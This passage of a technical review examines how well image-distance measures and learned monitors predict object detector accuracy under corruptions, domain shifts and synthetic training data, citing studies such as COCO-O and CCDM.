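| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.181 |
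| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.099 |

The monitor's estimates were good for Gaussian noise, probably because the training set still included three other kinds of noise. It also still included three other kinds of blur, but the estimates for glass blur were worse than the average curve. An operator can't tell in advance which of these cases a new fault will resemble.

Real faults also occur in combination, such as fog on a badly focused camera. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues trained monitors on 307 conditions, made from 15 degradations at varying strengths and some pairs of them, and then drew 710 new conditions. For comparison with the monitors, they built a lookup that estimates the probability of each of the 307 stored conditions and averages their stored curves, weighted by those probabilities.

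| New conditions | Monitor | Lookup | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single faults at new strengths (60) | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.160 |
| Familiar pairs at new strengths (234) | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Pairs never combined in training (416) | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.204 |

Both methods were far more accurate than the average curve, but their errors were roughly twice as large on combinations as on single faults. The monitor's lead on new pairs is small and uneven. It was the more accurate method for only 46% of all combinations, but its average error is lower because it makes fewer large errors. An operator who expects a known list of single faults could use the lookup, which is simpler. All the combinations are artificial and involve only two degradations each.

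Predicting a detector's failures from its features is an older idea. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2021), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a classifier to predict whether mAP on a single driving image would fall below a critical level. Its inputs were the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the last layer of a Faster R-CNN's backbone. On new images from the training dataset, KITTI or BDD, the classifier's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86.

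Average confidence predicted failures poorly. On KITTI its AUC was 0.32 for one detector and 0.36 for the other, so images with more confident boxes were more likely to be failures. This may be because missed objects have no confidence score. Predictors using features from a separate ImageNet classifier reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on KITTI, close to those using the detector's own features, but only 0.48 to 0.66 on the other dataset. Rahman and colleagues trained all the feature-based predictors on labelled failures, so none of these results comes from a distance alone.

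### Rain by day and clear weather by night

Becker and colleagues also examined real conditions, using BDD's labels for weather, time of day and type of scene. This time they evaluated the unchanged detector on vehicles and compared each condition with clear daytime images. Curves from two samples of the same condition differed by up to 0.44 on their scale. Rainy, snowy and overcast days differed from clear days by 0.41 to 0.50, hardly more than sampling noise. Nights differed by 1.77 to 2.36, even in clear weather.

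By day, snow barely affected how this detector found vehicles, even though it changes a street scene considerably. The type of road mattered more, with daytime city streets and highways 1.14 apart on a scale where sampling noise was at most 0.29. Some of this difference is unrelated to picture quality, because vehicles on highways tend to be further away. At the detector's input size, 82% of highway vehicles were less than 32 pixels tall, compared with 70% in the city. A distance computed on whole images would register both the snow and the change of road.

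Feature-based monitors trained on six combinations of scene and time of day estimated the vehicle curves with an average error of 0.031, compared with 0.068 for the average curve. A monitor that received only brightness statistics had an error of 0.037, and weighting each condition by its number of pictures brought both monitors' errors to about 0.029. Much of what the feature-based monitors learned may therefore be whether it was dark. For people at night, the average curve was a more accurate estimate than either monitor's.

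### A distance from clean pictures

The same group had earlier published a method that does rely on a distance. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, from February 2026, adds a small network to a detector's features and trains it to arrange pictures by how they are degraded instead of by what they show. It takes two photographs of different scenes, applies the same sequence of operations to both, such as blur followed by compression, and pulls their feature vectors together. It pushes apart pictures with different sequences. With $\mu$ for the typical vector of clean pictures and $z(x)$ for that of a new one, both of length 1, the score is

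$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu.$$

A picture whose vector points in the same direction as the clean ones scores 0, and one at a right angle scores 1.

The main experiments test only whether the score separates clean pictures from degraded ones. With YOLOv10-m, the AUC was 0.89 at the lowest severity and 0.97 at the highest. The detector's raw features, with no extra training, gave AUCs of 0.64 and 0.80.

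The supplement does contain one test against mAP, which compares the AUC with the relative loss of mAP for 120 combinations of 24 degradations and five severities. The Spearman correlation was 0.85 and the Pearson correlation 0.41. The paper attributes the difference between the two to the AUC's ceiling, a limitation it shares with the proxy A-distance. For JPEG compression, the AUC was already above 0.99 at the lowest severity. The AUC can rank degradations, but a linear fit would estimate the loss of mAP poorly.

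Even the rank correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts loss. Severity tends to raise both, and the analysis doesn't hold it fixed, whereas Sabour and colleagues did for classifiers. The 24 degradations are also of the kind used to train the network. The average distance from clean pictures rose at every step in severity for 17 of them, but for only 5 of 19 corruptions from the standard robustness benchmark. For Gaussian noise, impulse noise and defocus blur, the rank correlation between severity and distance was −0.9, so the distance mostly shrank as the pictures got worse. Since mAP fell with severity for most corruptions, distance and loss probably moved in opposite directions for these three, but the supplement doesn't report a correlation with mAP for these corruptions. The paper describes the score as a warning signal, not a calibrated predictor of failure.

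### Drawings, tattoos and bad weather

*COCO-O* goes beyond degraded photographs of ordinary objects. It collects 6,782 internet images showing COCO's 80 classes in six unusual forms, or domains: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4% on COCO to 16.4% on COCO-O.

The paper also reports the FID between each of six benchmarks and its clean counterpart, next to the relative loss of accuracy:

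| Benchmark | Content | FID | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | Artificially corrupted photographs | 41 | 49.8% |
| OOD-CV | Unusual photographs | 91 | 26.6% |
| Watercolor2k | Watercolours | 113 | 39.1% |
| COCO-O | Six domains | 132 | 55.7% |
| Comic2k | Comics | 147 | 71.5% |
| Clipart1k | Clip art | 148 | 59.8% |

Across these six pairs, the Spearman correlation between distance and loss is 0.77 and the Pearson correlation is 0.53. The main exception is the corrupted photographs in COCO-C, which have by far the smallest distance but cause almost twice the loss of OOD-CV. COCO-O is three times as far from clean COCO as COCO-C is, but its loss is only 6 points larger. Noise and blur can destroy the details a detector needs while the overall image still resembles a photograph. A conversion from distance to loss that was fitted on COCO-C and assumed loss increases with distance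 would therefore badly overestimate the loss on OOD-CV.

Six benchmarks are a small sample, and they aren't strictly comparable. Four use the classes of Pascal VOC, an older and smaller detection dataset, and the number of classes ranges from 6 to 80. Without the two COCO benchmarks, the four remaining pairs have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, which is encouraging, but a correlation that high is easy to get with four points. COCO-C has a single FID for its 15 corruptions. If that FID was computed by pooling the corruptions, opposite changes may partly cancel out, which would make it lower than the FID of a typical single corruption.

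Whether the distance orders COCO-O's six domains by loss is unknown, because the paper reports one FID for the whole collection. It does report mAP for each domain, here for a Faster R-CNN with two different backbones:

| Domain | ResNet-50 | PVTv2-B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Weather | 25.1% | 37.8% |
| Painting | 23.3% | 35.9% |
| Handmade | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| Cartoon | 13.9% | 22.1% |
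| Tattoo | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Sketch | 9.8% | 16.3% |

The rows follow the paper's ordering of the domains, from most to least visual detail in the objects. With the ResNet-50, mAP falls in exactly this order, so a human judgement about detail was enough to rank the losses. To be as useful, FIDs for the domains would have to give the same ranking. They should be computed from equal numbers of pictures, because small samples inflate the Fréchet distance and the domains range from 918 to 1,996 pictures. With the PVTv2-B2 backbone, tattoos are harder than sketches, the reverse of their order with the ResNet-50, so no distance computed from the images alone could rank the domains correctly for both detectors.

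The differences between detectors are much larger for the collection as a whole. The supplement to *COCO-O* lists 53 of the strongest detectors available in 2023. Two of them had nearly the same mAP on ordinary COCO pictures, 51.9% for a Cascade Mask R-CNN and 51.4% for GLIP-L, which was trained on large numbers of images paired with text. On COCO-O, the Cascade Mask R-CNN scored 25.5% and GLIP-L 48.0%, relative losses of 51% and 7%. The paper cautions that detectors with so much training data may already have seen drawings of this kind. That would make the pictures less of a shift for GLIP-L, but FID is 132 for both detectors because it compares the pictures only with COCO.

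## Object detectors trained on synthetic images

Developers who lack labelled photographs often add generated images to a detector's training set. To test properly which pool of generated images will help, they must train a detector on each one. Two studies from 2026 examine whether measuring a pool's distance from real images can replace that test.

The experiments in this section train a new detector on each set of synthetic images and test every detector on the same images, whereas the earlier experiments kept the detector fixed and changed the test images. Each distance therefore has to predict the score of a different detector.

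The results apply only partly to a fixed detector run on new images. The Fréchet distance and MMD are symmetric, so swapping the two sets doesn't change them. Suppose one set contains street pictures taken by day, and the other contains street pictures taken by day and by night. A detector trained on the first set will probably do badly on the night pictures in the second, while a detector trained on the second should do well on the first, even though the distance is the same. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a fixed detector loses at a given distance. They are more useful for showing what makes a distance large, especially scene composition, meaning the number, size and classes of the objects in a picture.

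In this section, a positive correlation means that pools closer to the real pictures trained better detectors.

### Six generators and three detection tasks

Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, used six image generators to make 3,000 pictures each for three detection tasks. A detector proposed the boxes and people corrected them. The team then added generated pictures to the real training set in seven amounts, from 10% to 150% of the number of real pictures, which makes 42 combinations per task. For each combination they trained one YOLOv11 detector from scratch and another that had already learned COCO. "Small" objects in the table cover less than 1% of the picture, and the scores are strict mAP:

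| Task | Objects per picture | Small objects | From scratch: real only | From scratch: best mix | Pretrained: real only | Pretrained: best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3.0 | 9% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Pedestrians | 5.1 | 68% | 45.6% | 49.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Potted plants | 1.8 | 37% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 49.2% | 49.8% |

The best scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the highest of 42 scores on the test images and comes from a single training run. When the team repeated three of the comparisons with three random seeds, the gain for pretrained pedestrian detectors disappeared, and the gain for pretrained plant detectors became an average loss of 0.8 points. The gain of 1.3 points for traffic signs persisted. The team did not repeat the comparisons that showed the two largest gains.

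For every combination, Marian and colleagues computed global metrics, including FID and an MMD, on features from Inception and from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They also computed five object-level metrics from the bounding boxes, such as the difference in the number of objects between real and generated images.

The amount of added data affects mAP whichever generator made the pictures. To see whether a metric identifies the better generator at a given amount $a$, the team fitted two lines,

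$$\text{mAP} = \alpha + \beta a + \epsilon, \qquad M = \gamma + \delta a + \eta,$$

where $M$ is the metric, and then correlated the remainders $\epsilon$ and $\eta$.

For detectors trained from scratch, no metric correlated significantly with mAP before the correction for the number of images added, after allowing for the number of tests, but a few did afterwards. Marian and colleagues stress the correlations that the correction weakened, rather than those it revealed. The global metrics were computed from samples of equal size, so they should hardly depend on how many images the team added. That number mainly adds variation in mAP that these metrics cannot explain, and removing it makes any real relation easier to see. Corruption severity, by contrast, raises both distance and error and so inflates their correlation.

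The correlations found were moderate. For potted plants, the correlation was 0.47 for the MMD on Inception features and 0.45 for a sliced Wasserstein distance. For traffic signs, similar distances had correlations that were weaker or had the opposite sign. With pretrained detectors, only one metric still had a significant correlation, 0.52 on traffic signs, where choosing the wrong generator barely reduces accuracy.

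Object-level metrics did no better overall. The most promising was the gap between real and generated images in the share of small or hidden objects, which was associated with mAP for pedestrians and plants. But across the six plant generators, its correlation with mAP was −0.14 with 25% added data, 0.71 with 50% and 0.43 with 100%. Six generators are too few for a stable ranking. For pretrained plant detectors, the correlation for a metric of overfitting went from 0.77 with 25% added data to −0.77 with 50%.

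Marian and colleagues also used the metrics to choose a generator at these three amounts. For potted plants, the MMD on Inception features identified the best generator every time. For pedestrians, the most successful metric never identified the best one, but the mAP from its choices was on average only 0.3 points below the best generator's. The team selected these metrics using the same results, so a developer with a new task should expect worse.

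### Pools that show the same scenes

The generators in that study differ in the scenes they produce as well as in how realistic their pictures look. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* holds the scenes fixed. One generator made 18 pools of 10,000 pictures. Each picture followed the layout of a real COCO photograph, so all pools had the same composition. The pools differed in how long the generator had trained, how many steps it took per picture and how strongly it followed its prompt (the guidance setting).

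YOLOv8m detectors trained from scratch on each pool of synthetic images scored between 11.0% and 19.9% mAP on real COCO photographs, compared with 24.6% after training on 10,000 real photographs. The pools are hard to tell apart by eye, so the detectors evidently depend on details that people overlook.

FID, a single global distance, separated the pools only partly. It had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with mAP across the 18 pools, but mAP also varied with the guidance setting. The six pools with the lowest guidance gave an mAP of 17.6% to 19.9%, the middle six 15.5% to 16.8%, and the highest six 11.0% to 12.4%. A distance that ranked these three groups correctly but ordered the pools within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.89. FID may therefore reflect little beyond the guidance setting.

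### More cars, same appearance

A change in scene composition can change a global distance even when every object looks the same as before. For example, a hypothetical feature that responds to cars might average 2 in quiet streets with one car and 8 in busy streets with many, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half the real pictures show quiet streets and half busy ones.

Pool A contains perfectly realistic pictures, but 90% of them show quiet streets. Pool B has the right mix of streets, but a rendering fault adds 1 to the feature in every picture.

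| Set | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance, all pictures | Fréchet distance within each kind of street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 5.0 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool A, fewer cars | 2.6 | 2.06 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Pool B, altered appearance | 6.0 | 3.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For pool A, the global distance is $(5.0 - 2.6)^2 + (3.16 - 2.06)^2 \approx 7.0$, seven times that for pool B, although only pool B changes what a street looks like. When quiet streets are compared with quiet streets and busy streets with busy streets, pool B has the larger distance.

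Neither order is necessarily right. A detector trained on a pool with few busy streets may well perform poorly in city traffic, so the missing cars matter. But if a fixed detector already handles both busy and quiet streets, a day with less traffic may not reduce its accuracy.

### Matching by count, size and class

The 2026 method, called CCDM, keeps the two effects apart. It sorts pictures into three groups by object count (at most one, two to five, six or more) and four by average box size, which makes 12 groups. A finer version also sorts them by their most common class. With $C$ for the pool, $R$ for the real reference pictures, $C_k$ and $R_k$ for their pictures in group $k$, and $w_k$ for that group's share of the reference set, the score is

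$$\text{CCDM} = \sum_k w_k\, D(C_k, R_k) + D(C, R)\cdot \text{JSD}.$$

$D$ can be any distance between feature sets. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the group shares of the two sets and is 0 when the shares are equal. The sum omits groups with fewer than four images in either set and rescales the remaining weights.

In the street example, pool B scores 1.0. Pool A has no difference in appearance within the groups but receives a penalty for its composition, which is 0.71 if the divergence uses natural logarithms and 1.02 if it uses base 2. The choice of logarithm can therefore change which pool looks better, because the formula doesn't set how much errors in composition should weigh relative to errors in appearance.

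The next table gives the correlation with mAP for the 18 generated pools and two detectors trained on real photographs. KID is an MMD computed on Inception features.

| Distance | No matching | Matched by count and size | Also matched by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on CLIP features | 0.918 | 0.866 | 0.976 |
| MMD on DINOv2 features | 0.584 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| KID | 0.888 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| Sliced Wasserstein on CLIP features | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.941 |
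| FID | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.007 |

Full matching clearly helped both MMDs but made FID useless, because the median group contained only 16 images, far too few to estimate a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix. MMD doesn't require one. Matching by count and size alone made both MMDs slightly worse, so matching by class mattered most here.

Matching probably helps by comparing similar scenes, which leaves less unrelated variation to hide small differences in appearance. It can't be correcting for differences in composition, because all the pools have the same composition. The published scores for the matched MMD on CLIP features support the similar-scenes explanation. They rank the three guidance settings correctly, and within each setting their rank correlation with mAP is still 0.60 to 0.77.

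But the improvement over the best alternative is small. The highest correlation without matching was 0.951, and 0.976 is the highest of 32 matched versions. On drone photographs, the best result rose only from 0.946 to 0.957. Any such distance can also miss differences in training set size. The two real training sets have the same CCDM score because the team computed it from the same 10,000 photographs, but the detector trained on all of COCO's roughly 118,000 training pictures reached an mAP of 50.0%, twice that of the other.

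Sample size also affects the results. With only 250 pictures per pool, FID's correlation fell from 0.88 to −0.23, while KID's fell from 0.85 to 0.68. Marian and colleagues computed their distances from samples of 153 or 179 pictures. These small samples may partly explain why FID did not stand out in their study and why an MMD worked best for potted plants.

### Pools with a skewed composition

The CCDM study tested composition directly by sampling sets of 3,000 images with too many or too few objects, unusual box sizes or a distorted mix of classes, and training a detector on each set. This time it used CMD, both with and without matching, to compare the moments of CLIP features. The last column uses only the box statistics.

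| Source of the pictures | FID | CMD, no matching | CMD, matched | Composition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generated COCO scenes | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Open Images | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| NuImages (driving) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Matching made a substantial difference only on Open Images, where the box statistics alone did even better. On the other three sources, ordinary FID was about as good as the matched distance. When the team rebuilt the generated sets with three seeds, the matched distance averaged 0.847 and FID 0.834, each with a spread of about 0.03. Global distances respond to composition, as the street example suggests, and in these sets a larger difference in composition usually meant a worse detector.

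Measures that use only the images, such as FID, cannot detect a change in the labels alone. In one experiment, researchers deleted the labels of the rarest classes from 30,000 generated images, reducing the number of labelled classes in stages from 80 to 10. The detector's mAP fell from 32.5% to 3.1%, while FID stayed at 11.81 because the pixels hadn't changed. CCDM rose from 0.0113 to 0.0158. Most of the fall in mAP occurs because a detector that never learns 70 of the 80 classes scores zero on them. Even if it still averaged 32.5% on the other ten, its mAP would be only 4.1%. These results do not apply to a fixed detector, because its training labels no longer change.

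Other evidence on composition is mixed. Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025), in *SDQM*, found that overlap in object counts and categories had the weakest correlation with mAP of the measures they tried. However, they had selected their image sets to vary in feature-based measures, so composition may not have varied enough to matter. Their own combination of measures reached a Pearson correlation of 0.87, compared with at most 0.59 for the existing metrics they tested. But computing it involves training a small YOLO11 detector on the pool for ten epochs, with part of the network frozen, and the score it predicts comes from the same type of detector after ten epochs.

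Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, compared twelve measures on 21 synthetic datasets for detection, segmentation and estimating the position of objects. The best measure of appearance had a Pearson correlation of 0.585 with performance on real images, and the best measure of spatial structure had one of 0.545. A formula combining one measure of each kind reached 0.834 on the data used to fit it. When fitted on ten datasets and tested on the other eleven, it had a median correlation of 0.755, so spatial structure seems to add information that appearance misses.

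### Matching pictures for a fixed detector

*Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) compared similar scenes before these studies did, using pictures from the video game GTA V and Cityscapes photographs. The game shows more sky at the top of the picture, where Cityscapes often shows trees. This difference in content increases a global distance such as KID, even if the game pictures look realistic, so the researchers compared small patches with similar content. Recolouring the game pictures to resemble the photographs only reduced KID from 41.4 to 41.3, but it reduced one of the matched distances from 11.0 to 4.9. The matched distance also used a different feature network from KID, so matching may not explain the whole difference.

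Scene differences can also distort comparisons made with a fixed network. *C-DFF* (2026) examines whether a driving network with frozen weights relies on the same parts of a scene in a real picture and its virtual copy. The two pictures must match in viewpoint and moment as closely as possible, because poor pairing inflates the measured distance.

An operator with unlabelled pictures would first have to find out what they contain. The CCDM paper tested detector output for this purpose by replacing the human labels on the real reference pictures with a detector's boxes. The correlation with mAP fell only from 0.976 to 0.936 with YOLOv8m, and to 0.965 with Grounding DINO. But these were ordinary photographs from COCO's training set, which YOLOv8m had probably seen in training. In fog, a detector may miss distant pedestrians and find too few objects in a crowded street. The matched distance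 would then compare that street with quiet ones in clear weather.
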